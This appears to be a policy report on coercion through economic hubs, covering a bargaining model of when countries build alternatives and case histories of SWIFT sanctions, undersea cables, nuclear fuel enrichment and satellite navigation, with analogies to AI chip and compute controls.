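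### What a hub owner gains from a limit

If the hub owner promises never to demand more than 10 and everyone believes it, the country in the worked example pays at most 10 whether or not it has an alternative. It therefore has no reason to build one.

However, the hub owner might not want to make that promise. With a 90% chance of coercion and no limit, the country invests, and the hub owner expects to collect 0.9 × 20 = 18. With a limit of 10, it expects only 9. With a limit of 35, the country would not invest, because the alternative would cost 15 to build and save it 15 in a crisis, or 13.5 on average. The hub owner would then expect to collect 31.5, and the country would expect to keep 68.5, compared with 67 under no limit. Both gain because the country doesn't spend 15 on an alternative that it would use only for bargaining.

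If the country finds a partner and its cost drops to 5, the limit of 35 no longer keeps it from investing. The hub owner would then have to lower the limit to about 25, so it has to know roughly what it costs its customers to leave. The limit of 10 works whatever the country's cost, because this alternative never pushes the charge below 20.

Clayton and colleagues get a stronger result because the countries in their model leave the hub completely if nothing restrains its owner. The owner then collects nothing, so it would be better off with even a small share of its customers' profits. They show that if the owner commits to taking a small enough share, foreign firms return to using the hub as much as they would if no state could coerce, and foreign countries gain too. The case for restraint is therefore stronger when users can leave the hub entirely than when they can only bargain a little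 harder.

Clayton and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the World Trade Organization and similar bodies. On their account, the United States gained from rules that limited only its own behaviour, because the rules kept other countries inside an economic system it dominated. They see the recent growth in threats, under both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, partly as a loss of commitment to such rules.

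This depends on whether the country trusts the hub owner. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the hub owner will keep to the limit of 10, the alternative saves it 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 on average. That is too little for a country that pays 15 for the alternative, but enough for one that has a partner and pays 5. A promise that would have worked early on may be too weak once other countries have started to build. Treaties and technical safeguards might make a promise more credible.

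### How fast power falls

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much a country would lose if a hub owner cut it off. The main ingredient is the rise in the price of imported supplies, which they calculate as

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where ω is the hub owner's share of the country's imports of a product and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. For financial services they set σ at 1.78, which makes replacement difficult. If the hub owner supplies 80% of imports, a cut-off raises their price about eightfold. At 90% it rises 19-fold, and at 95% about 47-fold.

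The country can fall back on domestic suppliers, so the overall loss grows more slowly. For one industry, the loss is proportional to

1/(1 − ς) × log(1 − m + m(1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1)))

where *m* is the share of spending that goes on imports and ς measures how easily buyers can replace imports with domestic supplies. Clayton and colleagues set ς at half of σ, and they use a σ of 6 for goods and other services. The table applies their formula and values to a country that imports a tenth of what it uses, counting the hub owner's power at a 99% share as 100.

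| Hub owner's share of imports | Power from finance | Power from goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 59 | 82 |
| 90% | 43 | 71 |
| 80% | 29 | 55 |

A rival that grows from 1% to 10% of the market for imported financial services removes more than half of the hub owner's power, and the next 10% removes much less. This supports the claim in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a small alternative can matter a lot, even if it never threatens the dollar's overall dominance. The essay also says that leverage "dissipates rapidly" when it compares a share of 95% with one of 85%. By the same formula, the hub owner keeps about three-fifths of its power at the lower share, which is a large loss but not a collapse.

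The estimates use 2019 trade data and treat each target as too small to affect world prices. In them, much of American power comes from finance and nearly all of Chinese power from manufacturing. Together with its allies, the United States often controls more than 80% or 90% of a country's imported financial services, so it could lose a lot of power if an ally refused to join in. Clayton and colleagues admit that the results depend heavily on σ, which is very hard to estimate. As σ approaches 1, production needs every supplier, and even one with a tiny share is as powerful as a monopolist.

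Market share is a poor measure of how much a rival AI chipmaker weakens U.S. leverage unless it is clear what buyers can do with its chips. If a Chinese accelerator can do most of the work of an Nvidia one, a 10% market share could weaken that leverage considerably. If it can't train the largest models, buyers who want to train them still depend on U.S. chips. Even a rival with excellent accelerators would remain vulnerable to a cut-off if it had no secure supply of high-bandwidth memory.

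Successful threats are hard to study because nobody has to carry them out. Clayton and colleagues had language models read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, which also discuss threats that no government has acted on. Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by spending more on domestic research, and Western firms mostly said they were complying with US demands to sell less to China. The increase in Chinese research fits the economic models' prediction of investment in alternatives. But executives tell investors what reflects well on the company, and some of the research might have happened without the controls.

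### The assumptions behind the results

The exits in the model depend on the assumption that governments know the hub owner will coerce them and act before it does. In Drezner's account of the dollar, by contrast, users did not expect coercion when they joined. A hub can become very large while its users think coercion unlikely, and the first serious use of coercion may then change many users' expectations at once. If a cut-off of one country raised everyone else's estimate of the risk from 20% to 80%, every country in the worked example would move from ignoring the problem to building an alternative. The model describes the outcome of this process better than its timing.

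The model also assumes that a country cannot build a new system after the cut-off. This is reasonable for finance, where losing access to payments harms a country within days. But installed AI chips keep running, so a country that loses access to new ones can start building an alternative after the cut-off and lose less than the model implies.

Clayton and colleagues model only one state that can coerce others and leave competition between several to later work. *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) models two superpowers, one of which moves first. If small countries depend little on the superpowers, neither becomes a hegemon. If dependence is moderate, the first mover keeps the other out, and if it is high, each forms a club of the same size. Greater dependence might therefore produce two blocs instead of one hub that every country is trying to leave. *Optimal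 Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) likewise compares one hegemon offering small states preferential trade agreements to two great powers competing for their loyalty. When a second hub competes for a target, the target's earnings without the first depend on what the second offers, so the first can demand less.

A large target can also retaliate. In the model, the hub owner loses nothing by cutting off one small firm, so the threat is always credible. Cutting off China reduces Nvidia's sales and might lead China to halt gallium exports. The figure of 40 in the worked example is therefore more realistic for a small country than for China, the main target of American chip controls.

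### If the control also prevents a catastrophe

In the basic model, every demand is a pure loss to the target, and only the hub owner benefits from the control. The general version adds a term for the effect that activities in one country have on people elsewhere, and Clayton and colleagues mention a hub owner that wants to shrink a rival's military research. The same term could represent a danger to everyone, such as a reckless AI training run, but they do not work out that case. This report's conclusions about it are inferred from the worked example and are not published results.

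Suppose the hub owner demands safety inspections that cost the country 10. The country accepts because refusing would cost it 40. The hub owner could then add demands unrelated to safety, such as a trade concession, that cost the country another 30, and the country would still comply. The threat that enforces the inspections therefore also allows the hub owner's demands to drift beyond safety. Clayton and colleagues assume that a hub owner with no commitment to limit its demands takes everything it can, so their model is not evidence that a real government would.

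Now suppose that an alternative outside the inspectors' reach adds to the danger, and that the country values its own share of the expected harm at 10. Building the alternative then costs it 25 in all, more than the 20 it could save, so it would stay even if it were certain of coercion. With a partner, its cost falls to 15 and the threshold returns to 0.75. Fear of the catastrophe discourages countries from leaving, but less than it should, because each country counts only the harm to itself. For a small country that counts the harm as 1, the threshold is 0.8 alone or 0.3 with a partner.

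The hub owner also has more to lose from exit, because any country that leaves may add to a danger the owner shares. It therefore has reason to limit its demands to well below the most other countries would accept, in case they can build alternatives more cheaply than it expects. But a promise never to cut anyone off would remove the threat that makes reluctant countries accept inspections, so the limit would have to apply only to other demands, and the owner could still completely cut off any country that broke the safety rules.

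If the hub owner trades exemptions from a safety control for unrelated concessions, other governments have reason to expect more coercion, which raises *p*. They may also start to doubt that the danger was ever real. If a government's estimate of the harm falls from 10 to zero, its threshold for leaving with a partner drops from 0.75 to 0.25, so it might leave even if *p* had not risen.

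## Case history: SWIFT and the dollar

Real governments have been slower to exploit their hubs than the governments in economic models. SWIFT is more than fifty years old, and its public statements and those of the governments that pressed it show who asked for what, in what order and for what stated reasons. These documents do not show how often a control stays limited to its original purpose, because people seldom write histories of hubs that officials left alone.

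### A network that kept its records to itself

In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a replacement called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. According to Farrell and Newman, its American competitors and many European banks worried about depending on MARTI, and a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 as an alternative. The founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using SWIFT to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

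Regulators helped SWIFT grow. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, the European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to widen access. The ruling gave more institutions fair access to SWIFT, so more came to depend on it.

Governments had noticed the records by then. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for data. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks that had made the payments.

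That position held for the rest of the decade, with help from inside the US government. In the late 1990s, CIA officers following Osama bin Laden's money worked out how to get into the network secretly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data* cites a former CIA official who said the Treasury blocked the plan because it did not want to anger the banks. A few years later the Treasury was running its own surveillance programme.

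### The subpoenas and the limit to terrorism

SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which put them under American jurisdiction. Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to serve SWIFT with an administrative subpoena. Such a subpoena doesn't need a judge's approval. The arrangement became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT at first handed over almost its entire database, and the Treasury built the tools to search it. SWIFT's board and the central banks that oversee it knew about the programme, but most of its customers did not.

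The programme began with weak control over who could approve new uses, because one department, the Treasury, could issue the subpoenas in secret. SWIFT negotiated limits, which *Statement of Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* described when the programme became public. An analyst had to explain how the target of a search was connected to a terrorism investigation, and SWIFT's auditors could watch searches as they happened and stop them. The Treasury also began to ask for less data each month.

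Levey told the Los Angeles Times that other agencies had asked to use the records for other kinds of investigation, and that the Treasury had refused, largely because it feared losing support for the programme and, with it, the data. He also disclosed that one analyst had lost access after running a search unrelated to terrorism. Levey was in charge of the programme, so his account is hardly independent, but the motive he gave for the refusal is believable because it was self-interested.

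American newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006. That autumn Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* reports that the commission also said SWIFT was caught between American and European law. The Article 29 Working Party (2006), in which Europe's data protection authorities meet, then agreed that the EU's privacy directive applied to SWIFT's messages. The Treasury responded in 2007 with written commitments on how it would use the data. In December 2008 the Belgian commission concluded that SWIFT complied with the law after all.

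Europe gained much more control when SWIFT moved the data. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that, from early 2010, messages between European countries stayed in its European data centres, where an American subpoena could not reach them. Washington now needed a treaty to get them. The European Parliament voted down an interim version in February 2010, and the Obama administration sent senior officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, to argue for the programme. The Parliament accepted a revised agreement that July.

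The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* sets out the terms for using SWIFT data. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for data stored in Europe. Independent overseers, one of whom the European Commission appoints, can block searches. The Treasury must destroy the data after five years. Analysts may search only for counter-terrorism purposes, and the terms expressly rule out searches to stop the spread of weapons. An American official tracing Iran's nuclear purchases in 2012 could not lawfully use these records, even though Washington was then trying to get Iranian banks removed from SWIFT.

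According to official accounts, this limit held. The two sides carried out six joint reviews between 2011 and 2022, and after the last one the Commission said it was fully satisfied. However, the reviewers had a stake in the programme, because the Treasury had passed European governments more than 160,000 leads by the end of 2022. The limit also covered only this programme, and in 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency was getting into SWIFT's network by other means.

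### Dollar clearing and secondary sanctions

SWIFT carries payment messages between banks but does not move money. Suppose an Indian refinery owes $10 million to an oil trader who banks in Dubai. Neither bank has an account at the US Federal Reserve, so each keeps its dollars at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent. The Indian bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent, which takes $10 million out of the Indian bank's account and passes it to the Dubai bank's correspondent. That bank then adds the money to the Dubai bank's account, completing a process called dollar clearing. Although the oil never enters the United States, both correspondents are subject to American law and have to stop the payment if it involves a party that the Treasury has blacklisted.

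The two banks could avoid New York by paying in euros, but secondary sanctions would still apply because they punish foreign firms for the business itself, whatever the currency. *Updating the Blocking Regulation* (Immenkamp, 2018) explains that a foreign bank that deals with blacklisted Iranian institutions can lose its correspondent accounts. A company can lose American loans and government contracts, and the US government can bar its executives from the country.

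Immenkamp notes that these penalties are hard to enforce against a company with no exposure to the United States. But the company needs a bank, and the bank usually does have exposure. Suppose the bank earns €2 million a year from customers who trade with Iran and €500 million from business that requires dollars. If there is a 1% chance that its Iranian business will cost it a year of dollar business, its expected loss is €5 million, so it drops the Iranian business. It would do the same at any risk above 0.4%. A small German machine maker with no US business then finds that no bank will accept its Iranian customer's money, even though US officials may not know the company exists.

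American export rules can have a similar reach. Airbus needed a US licence to sell aircraft to Iran because more than 10% of the parts came from American companies. The US government claims authority over foreign-made chips in the same way.

### Iran's banks, 2012 to 2016

The campaign to remove Iran from SWIFT began outside government. In January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, a group led by former American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the network to finance its nuclear programme, terrorism and repression. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. According to *SWIFT Sanctions* (Dubowitz, 2018), the Treasury lobbied against the measure, warning senators that SWIFT might cooperate less on counterterrorism and that Europe might build an alternative with China and Russia.

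The EU then banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them on March 17. In Swift (2012), its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" forced by the EU's decision. Congress did not pass its own law on messaging services until that summer, so the threat of American sanctions had worked before the power to impose them existed. Iran lost a good deal, since its institutions had reportedly used SWIFT more than two million times in 2010 and done $35 billion of trade with Europe alone through it, according to Finextra's *In unprecedented step Swift cuts off Iranian banks*. Iran's economy shrank by 5.8% in 2012, by one estimate that Dubowitz quotes, but oil sanctions also tightened that year, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

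With the cut-off, governments went from using the hub to watch terrorists' payments to shutting a state's banks out of it over its nuclear programme. The decision-making was much better than in 2001, because American pressure alone had not been enough and the EU's member states had to agree unanimously on a public law.

In October 2014, SWIFT also resisted calls to disconnect Russia after its annexation of Crimea and, separately, to disconnect Israel. Swift (2014) said that it "will not make unilateral decisions to disconnect institutions from its network" under political pressure, and that only governments could decide on sanctions.

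Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made sanctions relief a condition of any nuclear deal and prioritized ending the SWIFT ban. Under the 2015 agreement, the EU would lift its messaging ban once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had verified that Iran had taken the promised nuclear steps, as Swift (2016) recorded when the condition was met. Iran's central bank was back on the network by February 2016, according to MEED's *Iranian banks reconnect to Swift* (2016). Iran still could not receive dollars directly, because the United States kept its ban on Iranian access to the American financial system.

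The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the clearest example in SWIFT's history of governments keeping to a control's original purpose when they offered relief. The United States and the European Union traded SWIFT access for the nuclear limits they had wanted, and an outside inspector, the International Atomic Energy Agency, determined whether Iran had complied. An AI compute agreement could copy that arrangement.

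### Why the shared veto failed in 2018

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The IAEA had found that Iran was keeping its commitments, as the French minister Loiseau reminded her country's Senate (*EU countries "deeply regret" US Iran sanctions*, 2018). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then made twelve demands of Tehran. He wanted it to "behave as a normal country", and he cited missiles, cyberattacks and an alleged assassination plot in Denmark alongside the nuclear programme. The sanctions relief that Iran had earned through inspections now also depended on issues beyond its nuclear programme.

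Defenders of the policy can fairly answer that Congress never limited its 2012 law to nuclear weapons. OFAC's *How will the re-imposition of sanctions on November 5, 2018 impact...* (2018) lists support for terrorism as another ground for cutting off a bank. The policy's aim had drifted far from that of the EU's 2012 nuclear sanctions, but much less from that of the American statute. When two governments impose a control for partly different reasons, one may think it still serves its original purpose while the other thinks it does not.

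On November 2 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told reporters that SWIFT was "no different than any other entity" and would face sanctions itself if it served the Iranian banks on the new list (Iran Watch, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018). Three days later SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. A European Commission spokeswoman called the decision "regrettable" (Guarascio and Strupczewski, 2018). SWIFT now also calls the suspension regrettable and describes it as an isolated event.

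The EU could refuse to order a disconnection, but it could not keep a bank connected if SWIFT chose to remove it. It therefore lacked the veto that both it and the United States had until then seemed to have. In March 2017, SWIFT had already removed the last North Korean banks without an EU order. The Commission called the removal a commercial matter, and in 2018 Dubowitz cited it to argue that SWIFT could drop Iran in the same way. He also cited a SWIFT rule that allows it to expel users whose conduct falls short of accepted business principles.

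The EU's Blocking Regulation of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws, and the Commission added the new Iran measures in time for August 2018. But to punish a company, the authorities have to prove that it acted because of the American law and not for commercial reasons. Immenkamp quotes the Commission's admission that this is usually impossible. In its statement, SWIFT did not mention American law and attributed the suspension to the "stability and integrity" of the financial system, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). A case against SWIFT would have been difficult, whether or not its lawyers had the regulation in mind.

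The penalties were also very unequal. As Dubowitz reads the American law, the Treasury could have sanctioned SWIFT's officials or the banks represented on its board while SWIFT itself kept running. Those banks stood to lose their dollar business. If they broke the European rule, they faced whatever fine a member state chose to set, and states had hardly ever set one. In the best-known case, Austria charged the bank BAWAG in 2007 with closing Cuban customers' accounts to please an American buyer, but dropped the matter after Washington granted an exemption and BAWAG reopened the accounts. European firms had also chosen which law to follow by the time SWIFT did. Pompeo said that those of any size with American business had already left Iran, and five companies had asked Brussels for permission to comply with the American rules, according to Agence Europe's *Opposition continues between Europeans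 and Americans over sanctions on Tehran*. The banks' own federation said in a recommendation that the European rule, which was supposed to protect them, raised many concerns (EBF, 2018).

Joint control of a chip supply or a cloud service could fail for the same reason. If two governments must both approve a cut-off, but one of them can ruin the operator for continuing to serve a customer, the other's refusal does not protect that customer. To prevent this, the objecting government would have to be able to compensate the operator fully, or the system would have to make a cut-off physically impossible without both governments' approval.

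Washington showed a little restraint for reasons other than law. According to Lawfare, Mnuchin had reportedly opposed forcing Iran off SWIFT altogether, partly because Europeans might then build a replacement that the United States could not monitor. Clayton and colleagues' model would predict restraint when a country fears that others will leave a system it controls. Mnuchin also left a channel open for humanitarian payments, but he promised a blacklist of Iranian banks substantially longer than the one before the nuclear deal.

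### Russia's banks and reserves, 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to remove seven Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU initially left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because EU members were still buying Russian gas. It removed Sberbank in June and also cut off several banks in Belarus. SWIFT complied under an EU regulation, as it had in 2012.

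The allies also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which did not require SWIFT. A country's foreign reserves are mostly bonds and deposits at institutions abroad, so a government can forbid the institutions in its territory to sell them or pay them out. Russia still owns the assets but cannot use them. Most were in the EU, chiefly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Europe therefore had a chokepoint of its own, and a country that swapped its dollars for euros could still have its reserves frozen.

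By 2022, governments had used SWIFT against terrorism, then a weapons programme, then an invasion. Its use had drifted, even if every step was right, and European governments had agreed unanimously to the last two.

In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russia's central bank reserves indefinite under an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority. Until then, the freeze would lapse unless every member state agreed to renew it every six months, so any one government could end it. EU leaders also considered a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, which would have turned a means of pressure into a source of funds, but they decided to borrow the money on the markets instead.

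In November 2024 the United States blacklisted Gazprombank and warned foreign banks not to join SPFS, Russia's own messaging system. It was now using secondary sanctions to deter banks from using an alternative to SWIFT. According to Swift, the EU extended its messaging ban to more Russian banks in March and July 2025, and in July it replaced that ban with one on all transactions with them. Swift's published list of disconnections ends in July 2025.

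Access turned out to be harder to restore than to remove. In March 2025 the Kremlin made reconnecting Rosselkhozbank, a state agricultural bank, a condition of a truce in the Black Sea. Washington was open to easing trade in Russian farm goods but could not reconnect the bank on its own, because an EU regulation had removed it and the EU refused to reinstate it. The EU can remove a bank from the network by law and the United States can do so by threat, but both must agree to restore it, so a promise of relief from only one of them is less believable.

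The transatlantic split over Iran also ended in 2025, but this did not restore the veto. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal and triggered the return of UN sanctions that September. The EU also restored its own sanctions, including those on Iran's central bank.

### Whether the threats justified the steps

The defenders' best evidence is that each of the main steps answered a grave danger and that allies joined in. The Treasury credits the tracking programme with leads in the investigations of the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and the Paris attacks in 2015. In 2006 Lee Hamilton, the former vice-chairman of the September 11 commission, could not yet point to specific successes, so the case for the programme has grown stronger since then, though the evidence comes mostly from the Treasury itself. Dubowitz adds that the warnings of 2012 proved wrong, since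 SWIFT went on sharing data on terrorism and no credible alternative appeared, because in his view no legitimate bank would want to use one. He led the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which had lobbied for the cut-off, and he was writing before SWIFT acted in November 2018. He also advised officials to hesitate to use expulsion in "fluid geopolitical crises".

Critics object more to who judges the threats than to the individual threats. In 2006 Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists described the tracking programme's oversight as "Trust us". In 2018 France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the United States was not "the economic policeman of the planet". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Not very SWIFT* (2018) noted that Pompeo had explained whom the sanctions would hurt but not what larger strategy they served.

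The argument from allied support holds for the 2010 agreement and for the cut-offs of Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022. It does not cover 2018, the only time the partners disagreed, and that case matters most to anyone who hopes to keep a shared control to its purpose. Inspectors had not reported a new nuclear danger. A new US administration had decided that the existing nuclear deal with Iran was not good enough, and it could use the hub to act on that decision.

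## Case histories: cables, nuclear fuel, satellite navigation and satellite exports

Governments that fear a cut-off can try to build a replacement, and four older cases show how long that takes. Germany turned to wireless to bypass British telegraph cables, and European countries built uranium plants to avoid depending on American ones. China and the European Union launched their own navigation satellites, and European manufacturers tried to build commercial satellites without American parts.

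### Undersea cables

Private companies laid the first undersea telegraph cables in the mid-nineteenth century to carry business messages and news. By the late 1870s the cables reached Asia, Australia and South America, and most of the companies were based in London. Even in 1921, after decades of foreign competition, British companies owned more than 130,000 of the world's 298,000 nautical miles of cable, or about 44%, according to the Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*.

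The British government decided who could bring a cable ashore on British territory, although it did not run the cable companies, many of which were partly American. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016) describes how Britain refused landing rights to a German-American cable in the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations. The owners took the cable through the Azores instead. Britain also censored messages from South Africa during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which alarmed Germany and France.

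German officials came to believe that Britain was using the cables to spy on Germany and damage its reputation. With encouragement from Kaiser Wilhelm II, two electrical companies founded Telefunken in 1903 to make wireless equipment, and government contracts brought in 70% to 80% of its early revenue. Tworek argues that the Germans imagined much of the threat. In 1908 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was sure that the Marconi company planned a worldwide wireless monopoly, though he had no specific evidence. But the British government fell out with Marconi soon afterwards, and the Admiralty cancelled a contract with the company in 1913.

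The Germans were right to worry on the main point, however. In 1912 a British defence committee approved a plan to cut Germany's main international cables if war came, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*. In August 1914 a Post Office ship, the *Alert*, dragged a hook along the seabed and within hours cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world, according to BBC News' *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. Britain could cut the cables without controlling the companies that owned them, so private ownership gave Germany no protection.

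By then Germany had been working on wireless for eleven years. It had stations in all its major African colonies, in the Chinese port of Qingdao and on several Pacific islands, and Telefunken had built two on the American east coast. The station at Nauen, outside Berlin, was the only one in Europe that could reach North America, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Nauen let Germany keep sending news to neutral countries.

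But Allied forces seized or destroyed many of the colonial stations within about a year. In early 1915 roughly one in ten transmissions from Nauen failed to reach the United States. In 1916 the German government began planning a world network with large stations in neutral countries, at an expected cost of two to three million marks, but never finished it. The stations on Java had no reliable link with Nauen before the war ended. In China, Telefunken's Danish agent could reach Germany only through letters and telegrams to his family in Denmark, and he signed his contract over to a Japanese-linked company before Telefunken's money arrived. A country that has already lost its communications will find it hard to organize a replacement, which supports Clayton and colleagues' assumption that countries have to build before the cut-off.

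Anyone with a receiver could also listen to wireless messages, which was not true of cables. The British had captured the German navy's code books and were reading its messages, so by switching to wireless Germany escaped Britain's chokepoint effect but strengthened its panopticon effect. Competition from shortwave radio and the Depression nearly bankrupted the cable companies in the 1930s, about thirty years after Telefunken was founded and too late to help Germany in the First World War.

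Fibre-optic cables now carry most data between continents, and governments have again used them to gather information. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the National Security Agency and its British counterpart copied traffic from cables, often near the points where they come ashore. More recently, governments have fought over who may build cables and where the cables may land. In 2020 Google and Facebook dropped the Hong Kong branch of a Pacific cable after the US Justice Department objected to it. In August 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that presume against granting a cable licence to any company controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. Britain used the same power over landing rights in the 1890s, and now, as then, the other side looks for another route.

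### Nuclear fuel

Nuclear fuel is the closest parallel to a chokepoint for AI safety because the United States restricted it to prevent a danger to everyone. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors need 2% to 4%. The kind of plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it to the much higher levels a bomb needs, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel is also much closer to a weapon.

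The United States first tried to control nuclear technology through secrecy. A 1946 law cut off even Britain, its wartime partner, and American officials secretly tried to buy up the world's uranium until they realized it was too widespread. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. President Eisenhower then offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power if they promised to use American supplies peacefully and accepted inspection, but Washington kept enrichment technology to itself. SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts* gives two reasons. Officials feared that a national enrichment plant could produce material for weapons, and they realized that it would free its owner from dependence on American fuel. Both motives were therefore present from the beginning, and it is hard to say which one a particular refusal served.

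European governments wanted their own supply of enriched uranium long before Washington restricted American supply. France proposed a joint European enrichment plant in the talks on nuclear cooperation that began in 1955. The United States had far more enrichment capacity than its military needed, and it offered Western Europe plentiful cheap fuel, which discouraged the project. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hub owner weakens alternatives in the same way. France went ahead alone in 1960, despite strong American opposition, and built a plant that made material for its hydrogen bomb.

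In 1968 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. Their 1970 treaty created Urenco, in which each government can veto sensitive decisions such as technology transfers. France formed a second group, Eurodif, which became a company in 1973 with Italian, Belgian, Spanish and Swedish partners and decided the next year to build a huge plant at Tricastin. The plant needed the partners' guaranteed orders as much as their money, because a plant of that type is economical only at very large scale. Tricastin began production in 1979. The European Commission (2004) put its capacity at 10.8 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year, enough for about 90 large reactors.

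In the summer of 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for uranium enrichment. India had tested a nuclear device that May, but in a transcript published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, an official attributes the halt to a lack of capacity. According to the official, contracts for 323,000 megawatts of reactors had used up everything the three American plants could produce, even after planned improvements. Congress's audit office, the GAO, also treated the halt as a shortage problem, though it listed keeping American leverage abroad among the policy issues.

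The shortage continued, and the government hoped private companies would add capacity. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, the leading proposal was a plant costing nearly $3 billion that would open in the early to mid-1980s. The plant was never built. When the order books reopened after about five years, an official warned the NRC that the country was losing foreign customers. His evidence was weaker than it sounds, since Germany and Spain had given up four of the contracts because the reactors were cancelled or late.

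The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then tightened the terms of supply. Countries without nuclear weapons had to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, whereas the earlier rule had covered only what the United States supplied. They also needed American consent before they reprocessed fuel, which separates out plutonium, or transferred American nuclear material or equipment to anyone else. These conditions also applied to existing agreements, which customers had two years to renegotiate. In return, the Act promised a reliable fuel supply to any country that followed the rules.

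The best-known target was India's Tarapur power station, near Mumbai, which ran on American fuel under a 1963 agreement. The plutonium for India's 1974 test had come from a different reactor, but India refused to open all its sites to inspection. In 1980 the NRC turned down further shipments, and President Carter overruled it. In 1982 Washington and Delhi agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. India replaced its supplier within about four years of the Act without building anything, and it never accepted full inspection.

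Urenco and Eurodif both existed before the halt of 1974 and the Act that followed four years later, so those measures did not create the European enrichment industry. SIPRI records independence and profit as the motives for the European projects, at a time when nuclear power seemed certain to grow. American policy probably affected the size of the European business more than its existence. Customers could not place orders with the United States for five years, which gave them a good reason to try other suppliers, and the new conditions on old contracts were another reason.

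Non-proliferation policy had effects of its own. SIPRI concludes that secrecy delayed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it. In the mid-1970s Washington also pressed other countries to cancel purchases of French and German plants that could produce bomb material. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their defence, gave way, but Pakistan and Brazil did not. President Carter's 1977 decision to stop commercial reprocessing at home, and his call for others to do the same, met more suspicion. European critics pointed out that the United States had plenty of uranium and was behind Europe in reactors that use plutonium, so it would gain commercially if everyone gave up the technology.

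The United States was once the West's only commercial supplier of enriched uranium, but it lost that position over several decades. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the privatized American company, USEC, won about 41% of new long-term sales in 1998 and early 1999, when Urenco and Eurodif were also selling in the United States. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, USEC later closed its obsolete plants and went bankrupt, and Russia now controls about 40% of the world market. American underinvestment caused much of this decline, since USEC failed to develop a modern centrifuge.

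The European alternative also carried a proliferation risk. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan despite the Urenco governments' inspections and veto powers. Pakistan used the designs to make bomb material.

Between 1978 and 1980, 46 countries took part in an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Its enrichment group favoured a competitive market that developing countries could use freely, because a buyer with several sellers has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The study did not recommend going back to one supplier. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, had meanwhile agreed on common export guidelines. If the group's reasoning is right, a safety control can survive competition as long as every supplier requires the same inspections. Tarapur suggests that this is hard to achieve,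 since France took over the fuel supply without requiring India to open all its sites to inspection.

### Satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and let civilians use a less accurate signal. A GPS receiver works out its position from the times at which signals arrive from several satellites. Because the signals travel at the speed of light, an error of 300 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock makes the receiver misjudge the distance by about 90 metres. Under Selective Availability, the military deliberately varied the timing of the public signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Lopez, writing in the aviation magazine Flight International, put civilian accuracy at about 100 metres with Selective Availability on and 10 metres or better without it.

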